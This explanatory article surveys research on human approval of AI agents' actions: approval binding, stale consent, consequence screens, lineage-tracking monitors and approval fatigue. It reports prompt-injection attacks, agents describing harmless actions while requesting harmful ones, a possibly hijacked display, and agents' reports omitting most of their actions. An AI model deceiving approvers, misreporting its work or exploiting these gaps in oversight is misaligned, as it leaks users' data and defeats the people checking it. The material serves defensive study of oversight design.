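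A digest identifies a file without revealing what is in it. In an example from UT Austin lecture slides, a person approves the publication of a quiz. The record the person approves lists the student and the opening times, but represents the questions only by a digest. Nobody can change the questions unnoticed, but the approver has to read them somewhere else. The manager would also have to read her delivery schedule somewhere else if the dialog identified it only by its name and digest.

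The preview also must not leak the data. If an outside app displayed the preview, that app would receive the private data before the user had agreed to share it. According to OpenAI, when a call needs approval, ChatGPT doesn't send its details to an app's own display until the user approves.

### What if the call stays the same but its effect changes?

The effect of a tool call can change after the user approves it, even if its text stays the same. Suppose the manager approves an email to a mailing list called "timber-project", which has six members, all colleagues. Before the email goes out, someone adds the supplier to the list. The call still names the same list, so a digest of the call still matches, but the email now goes to the supplier too.

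*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent. Its proposed system, EffectGuard, simulates an action, shows the user the result, and checks the effect again immediately before the real action. If the effect has grown beyond what the user approved, EffectGuard blocks the action.

The researchers tested this on 1,377 actions that language models proposed in four simulated settings. When the user had approved only the tool, the session or the arguments, 7.8% of the proposals had an unsafe effect that went beyond the approval. EffectGuard allowed none of these and blocked no harmless actions. The researchers deliberately included interfaces in which effects could change, so the 7.8% is not an estimate for ordinary email.

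The seemingly simpler solution of looking up the arguments' real values and then freezing them was possible in only 49.0% of cases. Even in those cases, some unsafe effects got through, for example when the service filled in default values later. For the manager's email, the application would therefore need to lock in the list's actual members, and the mail service would need to deliver only to them.

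In *AID-Guard* (2026), the service that carries out an action likewise checks both the approved request and its own current state. This final check matters because an approval can remain in force after the facts behind it have changed, as happened in another five of the fixed advisories that Santos-Grueiro examined.

### What did the tests of these systems show?

Binding worked reliably in the tests, which is unsurprising because comparing two digests requires no judgement. Weng's prototype blocked all three actions that differed from the approved ones. Kodathala and colleagues simulated four kinds of interference after approval, such as changing a call's details or using an approval twice. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session, but never against their full system.

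Yet many toolkits for building agents don't bind approvals properly. Of the eight approval mechanisms in which Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding, three passed, one partly passed and four failed. In those four, someone able to resume a paused task or another component of the agent's software could change the agent's action after it was approved. The researchers didn't audit finished products such as ChatGPT or Claude, so the results don't show how well those products bind approvals.

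The value of a faithful display is harder to establish, because none of these tests involved people. Irshad and colleagues ran 293 trials with 13 attacks and 11 harmless tasks, using a program in place of the user. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no dialog, 72% with an ordinary dialog and never with their card. The agents completed 78% of the harmless tasks with the card and 80% with no dialog.

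Part of the fall from 72% to zero comes from how the researchers programmed the simulated user. With the card, it refused every action the software marked as high-risk, while with the ordinary dialog it refused only if the description mentioned an alarming action that didn't fit the task. The result shows that the software marked the right actions, but it doesn't show that a busy person would obey the warning.

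The card also wouldn't have shown the manager the sawmill's price. It displays the type of action, the destination site, the recipient, any amount of money and any uploaded file, but not the text of a message. The final check compares only some of these details, such as the recipient and the amount. If the manager had included the supplier's address in her request, the software would probably have rated the email low-risk and required a single tap.

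Kodathala and colleagues tested how a partial display affects the success of attacks, using a simulated approver that sometimes overlooks details. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time when the approver saw only the payee and amount, and 6% when it saw the full confirmation card. The partial display omitted details such as an email's subject, body or extra recipient. The researchers chose how often the approver would overlook each detail, so the direction of the difference is more informative than its size.

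Leaving the assistant's description on a complete card can also undo the card's benefit. In 609 test cases, the assistant described a harmless action while requesting a harmful one. An approver that compared the display with the user's task let 54% of the attacks through when it saw the description, and 3% when it saw the card. But an approver that believed the description whenever it was on the screen still let 54% through with the card. When the researchers removed the description, that rate fell to 5%. In a separate test, language models mostly ignored the description if they could see the real details, but people might not.

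### How much can software inspect?

Weng tested consent integrity on computer commands, which can be much harder to interpret than email. Weng's prototype prompts the user if it finds a danger or can't tell what a command does. Weng ran it on two public collections, one of ways to misuse ordinary programs and one of normal commands.

| Prototype's response | 1,330 ways to misuse programs | 28,798 normal commands |
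|---|---|---|
| Flagged as impossible to inspect | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Prompted for any reason | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Allowed without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype prompted more often for normal commands than for harmful ones, so a prompt by itself was not evidence of danger. Much of this was because the list of trusted programs was short. The prototype flagged 83.4% of the normal commands simply because their program wasn't on the list. A longer list would reduce prompts but could also let more misuse through, because every harmful command that passed without a prompt used a trusted program.

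Email should be easier, because an application can display text and addresses without analyzing what they do. Attachments and links are more like Weng's problem. A scanned page may need text recognition, software can't read a locked file, and someone can edit a linked document after the email is sent. If the dialog marked half of the manager's normal attachments as impossible to inspect, she would learn little from the mark about which ones contained the sawmill's terms.

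Weng's prototype also assumes, but doesn't enforce, that every action passes through it and that the agent can't tamper with the dialog. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) prove in *I-HITL* that no approval method on a computer the agent controls can guarantee that a human made the decision unless there is something trustworthy outside the agent's control, such as a suitable separate device. This result is most relevant to agents like OpenClaw.

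Using a separate phone made no measurable difference in Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, but they did not test an agent that had taken over the computer's display. A phone might then show the manager the real email while the computer showed her a false one.

Even with a trustworthy device, these systems don't decide whether a recipient should have the information. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that also checks where important details came from, so that text in an incoming email can't determine who receives the answer. That check doesn't help in the supplier case, where the right recipient would get the wrong content.

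### Why can't the dialog simply show everything?

A dialog that shows everything can be far longer than the reply the manager asked for. Suppose her 150-word reply comes with a 700-word quoted thread and an 800-word attachment (the lengths are invented). At 238 words a minute, she could read the reply in 38 seconds, but reading everything would take about seven minutes. She would probably skim it, as people do with long drafts.

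Kodathala and colleagues' card shortens long text, adds a warning and lets the user expand the text. That's more honest than cutting the text off without notice, but the manager could still miss the sawmill's price if they don't expand it. A better solution, where possible, is to send less. If the assistant leaves out the quoted thread and attaches only the relevant page, the manager has less to read and less information can leak.

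Hossain and colleagues also recommend showing information that isn't in the email, namely what the user originally wanted and the combined consequence of the agent's steps. This could reveal that the assistant had opened the sawmill's contract, but it would make the dialog even longer and wouldn't necessarily improve the user's decisions.

In the earlier example with invented values, approval stopped 36% of leaks. If the dialog showed everything to be sent, and the assistant sent exactly what the dialog showed, *d* would rise from 0.8 to 1 and approval would stop 45% of leaks. If the longer dialog also lowered *r*, the chance of a refusal, from 0.5 to 0.4, the share of leaks stopped would fall back to 36%.

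Weng leaves the question of whether people understand the display to future research. Kodathala and colleagues state a similar limit. They used Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, to prove that their system carries out an action only if the user has approved it, but one assumption was that the user decides from the trusted part of the card. When they removed this assumption, Tamarin found a case in which the user relied on the agent's false explanation and approved a payment to an attacker. The signature on the approval was still valid because it matched the payment exactly. Similarly, the digest of the manager's email would match whether she had read the sawmill's price or clicked "Approve" without scrolling down.

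## Does showing more evidence lead to better decisions?

A dialog can show the purchasing manager her whole reply but omit the fact that would make her refuse to send it, such as where the assistant found a price. Hossain and colleagues tested how people decide when the approval screen includes such facts. People approved fewer harmful actions as the screen showed more, but they took longer than with a short prompt and rejected slightly more harmless actions.

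### When nothing in the request looks wrong

In the paper's invoice example, planted text leads an agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, report.csv, for an auditor who should receive only summary totals. The auditor is the right recipient, so only the attachment violates the user's instruction, and the confirmation request shows just the file's name.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the request to earlier events. A local violation is visible in the request itself, as when an agent proposes to send a file to someone the user has ruled out. Highlighting the recipient helps people catch local violations, but it doesn't help them catch the one involving the auditor's file.

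Users' ability to spot a violation in the request depends partly on how much the dialog displays. If the dialog opened report.csv, the user could see the raw rows and compare them with the instruction. But the contents don't always show where the information came from. Suppose the manager's draft email to the supplier mentions that a competitor charges 8% less, without naming the sawmill. She could read the whole email and still not know that the assistant worked out the figure from a confidential contract.

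### Four screens for the same decision

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities and assigned 20 of them to each of four approval screens. After two practice rounds, each volunteer judged 12 proposals, half of them harmful. The proposals came from email and calendar tasks, cloud documents, and procurement, and some followed a 12-step workflow.

| Screen | What the reviewer sees | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Median time |
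|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | A conventional prompt that briefly describes the action | 55.0% (66 of 120) | 91.7% (110 of 120) | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | The description and the tool call's real details | 43.3% (52 of 120) | 90.0% (108 of 120) | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The details, the user's original instruction and every earlier event in time order | 32.5% (39 of 120) | 87.5% (105 of 120) | 38.6 s |
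| Consequence screen | The same facts as the log, arranged around what the action would do | 24.2% (29 of 120) | 85.8% (103 of 120) | 33.2 s |

The consequence screen shows the user's exact instruction at the top. The file's history and the details of the proposed transfer appear below it, followed by a statement connecting them, just above the buttons. In the invoice example, the statement begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the action would send that file to the approved auditor. It doesn't include a verdict on whether this is a violation, because that would have given the volunteers who saw this screen information that the log group lacked. Reviewers can open and check the events behind the statement.

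The consequence screen made volunteers more selective, not just more likely to refuse. Approvals of harmless proposals fell only from 91.7% to 85.8%. They would have fallen to about 40% if the screen had cut both kinds of approval in the same proportion. Volunteers also understood the situation better, answering 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly with the consequence screen, compared with 57.1% with the short description.

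But the extra evidence made the job harder. Scores on a workload questionnaire averaged 27.3 with the short description, 43.0 with the consequence screen and 44.3 with the log. Tang and colleagues also found that the split screen for supervising a web agent added to people's mental load.

The median decision took about 17 seconds longer with the consequence screen than with the short description, which would add nearly five hours over 1,000 drafts. If one draft in 1,000 leaks, as in the earlier invented example, the manager would spend roughly 15 extra hours reading for each additional leak she stopped. This estimate is rough because it treats medians as averages and assumes she stays as attentive as the volunteers. Fifteen hours may be worthwhile to protect a major contract, but it is a lot to spend on routine replies, so it would make sense to reserve the fuller screen for drafts that draw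 on confidential files.

### Which addition made the difference?

Volunteers approved 37 fewer harmful proposals with the consequence screen than with the short description. Adding information accounts for 27 of the 37, and rearranging it accounts for the other 10.

Exact arguments alone account for 14. They help when the reader understands them, as with an email address, but some are too technical. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of agents and file systems, found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to the problem in 31 of 290 incident reports. These prompts showed a command instead of its effect on the user's files. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine but can execute any code hidden in the script.

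The log accounts for another 13, but it added both the user's instruction and the agent's history, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A fifth screen, with the instruction but no history, would have done so. The volunteers were judging proposals against someone else's instruction, which the two simpler screens didn't show, so some of the log's benefit may have come from seeing the instruction. The manager wrote her own request and would gain less from seeing it again, unless the task had run so long that she had forgotten the wording.

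There is weaker evidence that rearranging the facts helps. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, after adjusting for task type, workflow length and proposal order. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under their model, runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The effect on harmless proposals is similarly uncertain, with an estimated fall of 1.7 points and an interval from a 10.9-point fall to a 7.5-point rise.

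The experiment was too small to answer this question, with only 20 people per screen. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting the observed difference would take at least 76 people per screen, and more if each person's decisions tend to be similar. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory and didn't register it in advance. They don't report whether they assigned people to screens at random. Half the proposals were harmful, a far higher share than in everyday use.

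The results for different kinds of violation are smaller still, and the groups overlap.

| Harmful proposals | Approved with the log | Approved with the consequence screen |
|---|---|---|
| Violation visible in the request | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Violation visible only in the history | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Workflow of 12 steps | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Violation that depends on several linked steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

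The numbers are too small to show that the consequence screen works better for some violations than others, but the bottom row suggests a weakness. If the sawmill's price passed from the contract to a spreadsheet, then to meeting notes, then to the draft, one sentence above the buttons might not explain the connection. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account might work better in such cases.

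Organised evidence also seems to help AI monitors. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, arranged records of coding agents' work into a graph. In most tests across eight models, monitors were better at finding decisions that a user should check when they had the graph.

### How does the software know where the data came from?

The consequence statement depends on lineage tracking, which records the sources behind each file or message. A trusted recorder logs the actual arguments and effects of every tool call the agent makes. It does not rely on the agent's own description of its work, which can omit most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared coding agents' reports with independent records of their sessions and found that the reports mentioned only about one action in eleven.

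If *L*(*z*) is the set of sources behind an item *z*, and the agent writes a new item *z*′ from the inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the tracker applies the rule

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

The new item inherits all the sources of everything used to make it. In the invoice example, report.csv inherits the raw invoice rows as sources. If the agent copied the file under another name, the copy would inherit them too, so the new name wouldn't hide where the contents came from.

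The tracker lists a source even if the agent copied nothing from it. This makes the tracker less likely to miss sensitive data, but it can also make a harmless email look suspicious. If the manager's assistant opened the sawmill contract and then wrote a reply containing only delivery dates, the record might still list the contract as a source.

Before the agent carries out an important action, a monitor works out the action's effect and compares it with the user's instruction. It then returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when the record is incomplete, so that missing evidence isn't treated as a sign of safety.

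Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately from the volunteers. It detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On 120 harmless actions, it gave five false alerts and two unknowns. As with people, violations visible only in the history were harder to catch. The monitor detected 69 of these 80 violations (86.2%), compared with 38 of the 40 visible in the request (95%).

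The researchers then let the software block every action that the monitor marked as a violation or unknown, with no person involved. For an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of attacked runs that ended in harm fell from 43.3% (52 of 120) to 5.0% (6 of 120). For an agent running on Qwen3-8B, the number of such runs fell from 58 to 7. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

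These are good results under favourable conditions. The tests used variations on 24 attack scenarios, and the attacker couldn't tamper with the recorder or the user's instruction. The monitor caught 75.0% of the violations visible only in the history when the attacks were adapted to it. With part of the record withheld, it caught 63.8%, and blocking every unknown reduced the share of harmless runs completed to 76.7%. An office assistant may work through several companies' mail, storage and calendar services, and the record would have gaps wherever one of them didn't report the assistant's actions.

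By removing parts of the monitor, the researchers could also see what it depends on.

| Version of the monitor | History-only violations detected | False alerts on harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 | 5 of 120 |
| Without the links between items | 48 of 80 | 6 of 120 |
| Without a memory of earlier steps | 16 of 80 | 3 of 120 |
| Without the user's instruction | 30 of 80 | 15 of 120 |

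Depending on the user's instruction is a problem in the manager's case. The user in the invoice example said what the auditor could receive, but the manager only asked for a reply about delivery dates. She didn't expect the sawmill's prices to come up, so she never told the assistant to keep them private. Unless her company has recorded a rule about contracts, the monitor may find no violation. The screen could still help by stating that the draft uses figures from the sawmill contract, since she would know why they shouldn't be there.

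The volunteers always saw correct consequence statements, but a real monitor sometimes misses a violation. If the monitor detects 89.2% of violations and people refuse 75.8% of those it explains to them, they would stop roughly 68% of all violations, nearly the same as the 67.5% that volunteers refused with the plain log. People would probably also refuse some of the violations the monitor missed, so the consequence screen might keep part of its advantage, but the monitor's errors could cancel much of the benefit of rearranging the facts.

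### Clearer evidence can also create false confidence

The same risk appears in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which studied how people check an agent's finished work. Its three studies each involved 12 people at a large technology company and used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows a trace of its steps.

People missed small errors that changed the result. In one task, the agent had to compare an aquarium's annual passes with its daily tickets for a family of four. In six runs, it couldn't find the youth price, so it used an estimate, and only three of the six participants noticed.

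The researchers next tried three ways of summarising the trace. Participants identified 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 15 of 23 with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy. The tasks differed between designs, so the ranking is only suggestive. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The manager could make the same mistake if her dialog listed the assistant's steps, because searching her mail, consulting a contract and drafting a reply all sound like sensible ways to answer a supplier.

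For the final study, the researchers built the checklist into the trace. The new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each one to highlighted evidence. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with the original trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
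| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The paper's averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the correct answers, two of which participants had rejected with the original trace. In the terms used for approval dialogs, the new display raised the legitimate approval rate and left the unsafe approval rate unchanged.

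With so few participants, these results are uncertain too. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for the rise in false confidence barely excludes it. Participants could also redo the task themselves in a browser, which may have narrowed the difference in accuracy.

The new display may have raised confidence partly because it repeated the agent's mistakes. The researchers wrote its annotations by hand, and they gave a requirement a green tick even if the agent had wrongly claimed to have met it. The consequence screen instead takes its facts from a recorder, but if the recorder is missing data, the screen could also give false reassurance. Hossain and colleagues say a future study should test whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong statements.

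In a similar experiment with 14 people, participants were also faster and more confident when the relevant evidence was highlighted, but not clearly more accurate. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) compared an ordinary record of a web agent's work with a system that picks out the web pages behind the agent's answer and highlights the relevant parts. In a sample of the agents' records, only about a quarter of the steps were useful for checking the answer. People who reached the right answer took 130 seconds on average with the system and 168 without it. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1%, a difference that could easily be chance, while average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Some participants accepted the agent's answer after checking only that it had taken the steps they expected.

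Hossain and colleagues' data seem to contradict this pattern. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between how confident people were and whether they were right, fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the consequence screen. A lower score is better.

But people who are right more often can get a better Brier score without becoming better judges of their own accuracy. If volunteers had always reported confidence equal to their group's accuracy, the score would still have fallen from 0.216 to 0.155. That drop is most of the observed improvement, so the data don't show whether the people who approved harmful proposals were any less confident.

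Learning about past mistakes may not correct this either. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants that the automatic checks on the agent's code covered only basic functions, and halfway through the session showed them how their own solutions had done. Average confidence on the tasks with hidden defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

In all of these experiments, people knew their job was to judge an agent's work, so they had a reason to read what was on the screen. People with other work to do may not read it. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skip the reasoning an agent displays, or give up partway through, because it takes too much time or attention.

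## Does attention fade as approvals pile up?

The purchasing manager may have to approve her assistant's emails every working day for months. The best-known figures on how people respond to repeated approval requests come from programming. Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, and describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97%.

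### What does a 93% approval rate mean?

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Claude Code's users refused about 70 requests in 1,000, probably far more than were dangerous. In many of those cases, they may have wanted the agent to do the job another way.

The overall rate also hardly depends on how users treat harmful requests. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *L* the legitimate approval rate and *U* the unsafe approval rate, then

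overall approval rate = (1 − *h*) × *L* + *h* × *U*

Suppose 0.1% of requests are harmful and users approve 93% of the legitimate ones. The overall approval rate is then 92.9% if users refuse every harmful request and 93.0% if they approve every one. The difference is so small that a company could track the overall rate for years without learning whether its users ever stop an attack.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. This suggests they still read some of what they are asked to approve. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, so a user who read both with equal care would probably still reject more plans.

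Researchers could get better evidence of inattention by planting harmful requests among ordinary ones and counting how many people refuse them. Decision times and eye tracking can also help, although a quick click may only mean that the user recognised a familiar request.

### One dangerous command in a working session

Anthropic ran a test of the first kind. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code in an environment built for the test. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

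Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fading attention could be the cause, but Anthropic doesn't explain how the timing of each planted command was chosen. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, they would make up a larger share of the testers who saw late commands, and the refusal rate would fall even if nobody's attention changed.

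The early figure may matter more than the decline. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even near the start of a session, so the buildup of prompts doesn't explain most of the failure. Some testers may already have had the habit of clicking "approve", and others may not have understood the command. If testers had stayed as alert as they were at the start, *r*, the chance that a user refuses a leak the dialog shows, would still have been roughly 0.17 on this task.

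Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automatic checks the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also had little to lose because the project wasn't theirs, and a manager approving an email sent under their own name may take more care.

### What did people do with browser warnings?

Web browsers provide a much larger record of how people respond to security prompts in ordinary life. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw over about two months. Users heeded most warnings about malicious software and phishing. They clicked through 7.2% of the malicious software warnings in Firefox and 23.2% in Chrome. For phishing warnings, the rates were 9.1% in Firefox and 18.0% in Chrome.

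Certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't verify a website's identity, did worse. Users clicked through 33.0% of them in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Certificate warnings are also more often false alarms. A badly configured but harmless website can easily trigger one, whereas Akhawe and Felt describe false alarms about malicious software and phishing as negligible.

Confirmation dialogs are closer to the certificate warnings, and probably worse. They appear before harmful and harmless emails alike, and nearly all are harmless. Someone who leaves a suspicious website can often find what they wanted elsewhere, but a manager who rejects a draft still has to answer the supplier.

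Among Chrome's certificate warnings, people clicked through the most common type most often and fastest.

| Problem with the certificate | Share of warnings | Clicked through | Time by which about half had clicked through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser doesn't trust the issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 s |
| Name doesn't match the site | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 s |
| Certificate has expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 s |

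Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign of warning fatigue and recommend limiting the number of warnings people see. Another possible reason is that Chrome at the time didn't remember a user's earlier choice, so someone who visited the same harmless site every morning got the same warning each time and had good reason to dismiss it quickly. The manager might be just as quick, and just as reasonable, when she approves the tenth delivery note to the same haulier. The danger is that she gives the eleventh email the same two seconds when it contains the sawmill's prices.

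People clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, which suggests that few would open the full email if an assistant put it behind a "Details" button. Extra clicks didn't deter people much either. Firefox required three to get past a certificate warning, and about 85% of the people who reached the last step went ahead. Adding "Are you sure?" to the manager's dialog would probably add a click without making her much more likely to stop.

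Akhawe and Felt's work is also a reason for caution about Anthropic's 13.6%. People in earlier laboratory studies clicked through certificate warnings more often than Firefox users did in real life. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers could have reasoned the same way.

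Browser makers later persuaded more people to heed certificate warnings. eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* describes a redesign that used graphics to promote the safe choice. Many more people followed the advice, but relatively few understood the threat. A browser can steer everyone away from a suspicious site even if they don't understand why, but an email dialog that steered everyone towards refusing would stop the manager's ordinary correspondence along with the leaks.

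### Habits learned from other dialogs

The manager may already be in the habit of approving dialogs before she uses an AI assistant. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The versions varied in features such as the politeness of the request and the wording of the buttons. The more a version resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite requests and buttons that emphasised free choice lowered acceptance.

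Böhme and Köpsell argue that years of licence agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one. They used response times and visits to the help page to separate considered answers from automatic ones. Their result is a reason not to give a confirmation dialog the same layout and blue button as every other box on the screen.

Ordinary notifications may have a similar effect. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2025) examines how habituation, the decline in attention to a repeated prompt, can transfer from one kind of message to another. People learn to disregard routine notifications, then do the same with security warnings if they confuse the two. Users who dismiss calendar notifications several times a day could therefore pay less attention to an assistant's confirmation dialogs, even if those appear only twice a week.

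### How fast does attention fade?

Habituation to warnings starts early. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a brain-scanning study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped dramatically the second time people saw a warning. It fell further with later viewings.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) had 15 people look at pictures of software in a scanner for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days. The pictures included 40 security warnings shown four times a day. An eye tracker counted how often their gaze settled on each picture, and the average fell from 9.1 times on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight.

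People may look less closely at a warning and still obey it just as often. The same researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 102 students used their own phones to download and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the app store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested any of four permissions, such as recording audio at any time, and had tested them on those four.

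About half of the students saw a warning that always looked the same, and the others saw a polymorphic warning, which changed its appearance through colours, symbols or animation.

| Warning | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same appearance every time | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |

Changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning reduced the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. The odds of rejection were roughly twice as high when a risky warning followed at least a day without any, though this result only just reached statistical significance.

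The decline occurred even though students saw fewer than five warnings a day, or 71 each over the three weeks. A manager who approves 20 emails a day would reach that total on her fourth day. The differences between emails don't help much. The permissions in the fixed warning also changed from app to app, and students still stopped catching the bad ones.

The drop from 87% to 55% is a fall in *r* in the formula for the approval step. Suppose, using the invented values from earlier, that *a*, the chance that a dialog appears, is 0.9 and *d*, the chance that it shows the leak and binds to it, is 0.8. Approval would then stop 63% of leaks at first and 40% three weeks later. With a changing design, it would stop 55% of leaks. The manager would probably start below 87%, because she has no list of four forbidden phrases to look for.

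It's unclear how long the benefit of a changing design lasts. Vance and colleagues rotated 16 versions over three weeks, but people might get used to the variety itself over a year. A dialog that never looks the same may also be easier to imitate, since users have no fixed appearance to compare it with. And the manager can notice the new colours without reading the sentence about the sawmill.

Vance and colleagues also summarise two earlier online experiments on whether people notice new text in a familiar dialog. In the first, participants saw the same message repeatedly in quick succession, and when its contents changed, only 14% noticed immediately. In the second, showing the dialog more frequently cut the share who noticed immediately to a third.

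### Why are rare leaks easier to miss?

Rarity, as well as repetition, can make people miss things. People who search for something, such as a weapon in X-ray images of luggage, miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It happens partly because people who almost never find anything stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before raising an alarm.

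When half of the requests in an experiment are attacks, volunteers soon learn that refusing is often right, whereas a manager at work learns that it is rarely right, because nearly every refusal would only delay a harmless email.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of separating skill from caution, gives a sense of how large the difference could be. It assumes that every request arouses some suspicion, that harmful ones arouse more on average, and that the reviewer refuses whenever suspicion passes a threshold. If *F* is the share of harmless requests refused and *H* the share of harmful ones refused, then

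*H* = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*F*) + *k*)

where *k* measures how well the reviewer can tell the two apart and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 8.3% of harmless proposals and 45% of harmful ones when they saw a short description, which gives a *k* of about 1.26. The table keeps that skill constant and raises only the threshold for refusing.

| Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
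|---|---|
| 8.3% (measured) | 45% (measured) |
| 3% (calculated) | 27% |
| 1% (calculated) | 14% |

The middle row roughly matches how often Claude Code's users refuse. A reviewer who became that reluctant to refuse would miss far more harmful requests, even if they could recognise them just as well. The true drop in the number caught could be bigger, since people who expect nothing harmful may also read less, which would lower *k* too.

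Anthropic's test fits this pattern. Each session included one dangerous command, and testers refused 13.6% of these commands, compared with 45% in the four-interface experiment. But the two groups judged different kinds of requests under different conditions, so the rarity of dangerous requests may explain only part of the gap.

An experiment with frequent attacks can still help designers compare dialogs. If a clearer screen makes people better at telling harmful from harmless, some of that advantage should remain when attacks are rare. The refusal rate, which determines how many leaks the approval step stops, is harder to carry over. Even the app-store experiment, where more than a third of the warnings were risky, may have overstated people's vigilance.

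Using so many attacks per person lets researchers recruit fewer people. Hossain and colleagues got 480 judgements of harmful proposals from 80 people by showing each person six. If each person had seen only one, as in Anthropic's test, they would have needed 480 people.

### What do programmers say about their own attention?

Another source of evidence is people's reports of their own habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. The 107 who answered the permission questions could choose more than one description of how they handle requests.

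| How they handle permission requests | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

About a third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the real share is higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds. A third interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to meet a deadline.

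These answers seem to conflict with Anthropic's test, in which fewer than one tester in seven refused an obviously dangerous command. The two studies had different participants, and the practitioners volunteered for a study about permissions, so they may care about permissions more than most people do. People can also believe that they read carefully and still miss the one request that matters.

The survey suggests that people ration their attention instead of losing it altogether. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. That is sensible, but it would do little for the manager, because she asked for a reply to the supplier and expects to see a draft.

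Nearly all of the evidence about agents comes from programming, and approvals may work better or worse for email. A manager can read an email more easily than a programmer can work out what a long command does, and her AI assistant will probably ask for approval less often than a coding agent. But she can't recall an email once the recipient has read it, whereas programmers can often undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version of a file. Among the surveyed practitioners, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, so many of them may never have approved an AI-written email.

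### How often should an assistant ask?

In April 2023, well before these studies of agents, Willison wrote in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* that human approval was the best available defence against hijacked assistants, but predicted that it wouldn't work well. He argued that an assistant is supposed to remove tedium, so having to approve everything it does defeats the purpose. He also expected "dialog fatigue", with users learning to click "OK" as fast as possible.

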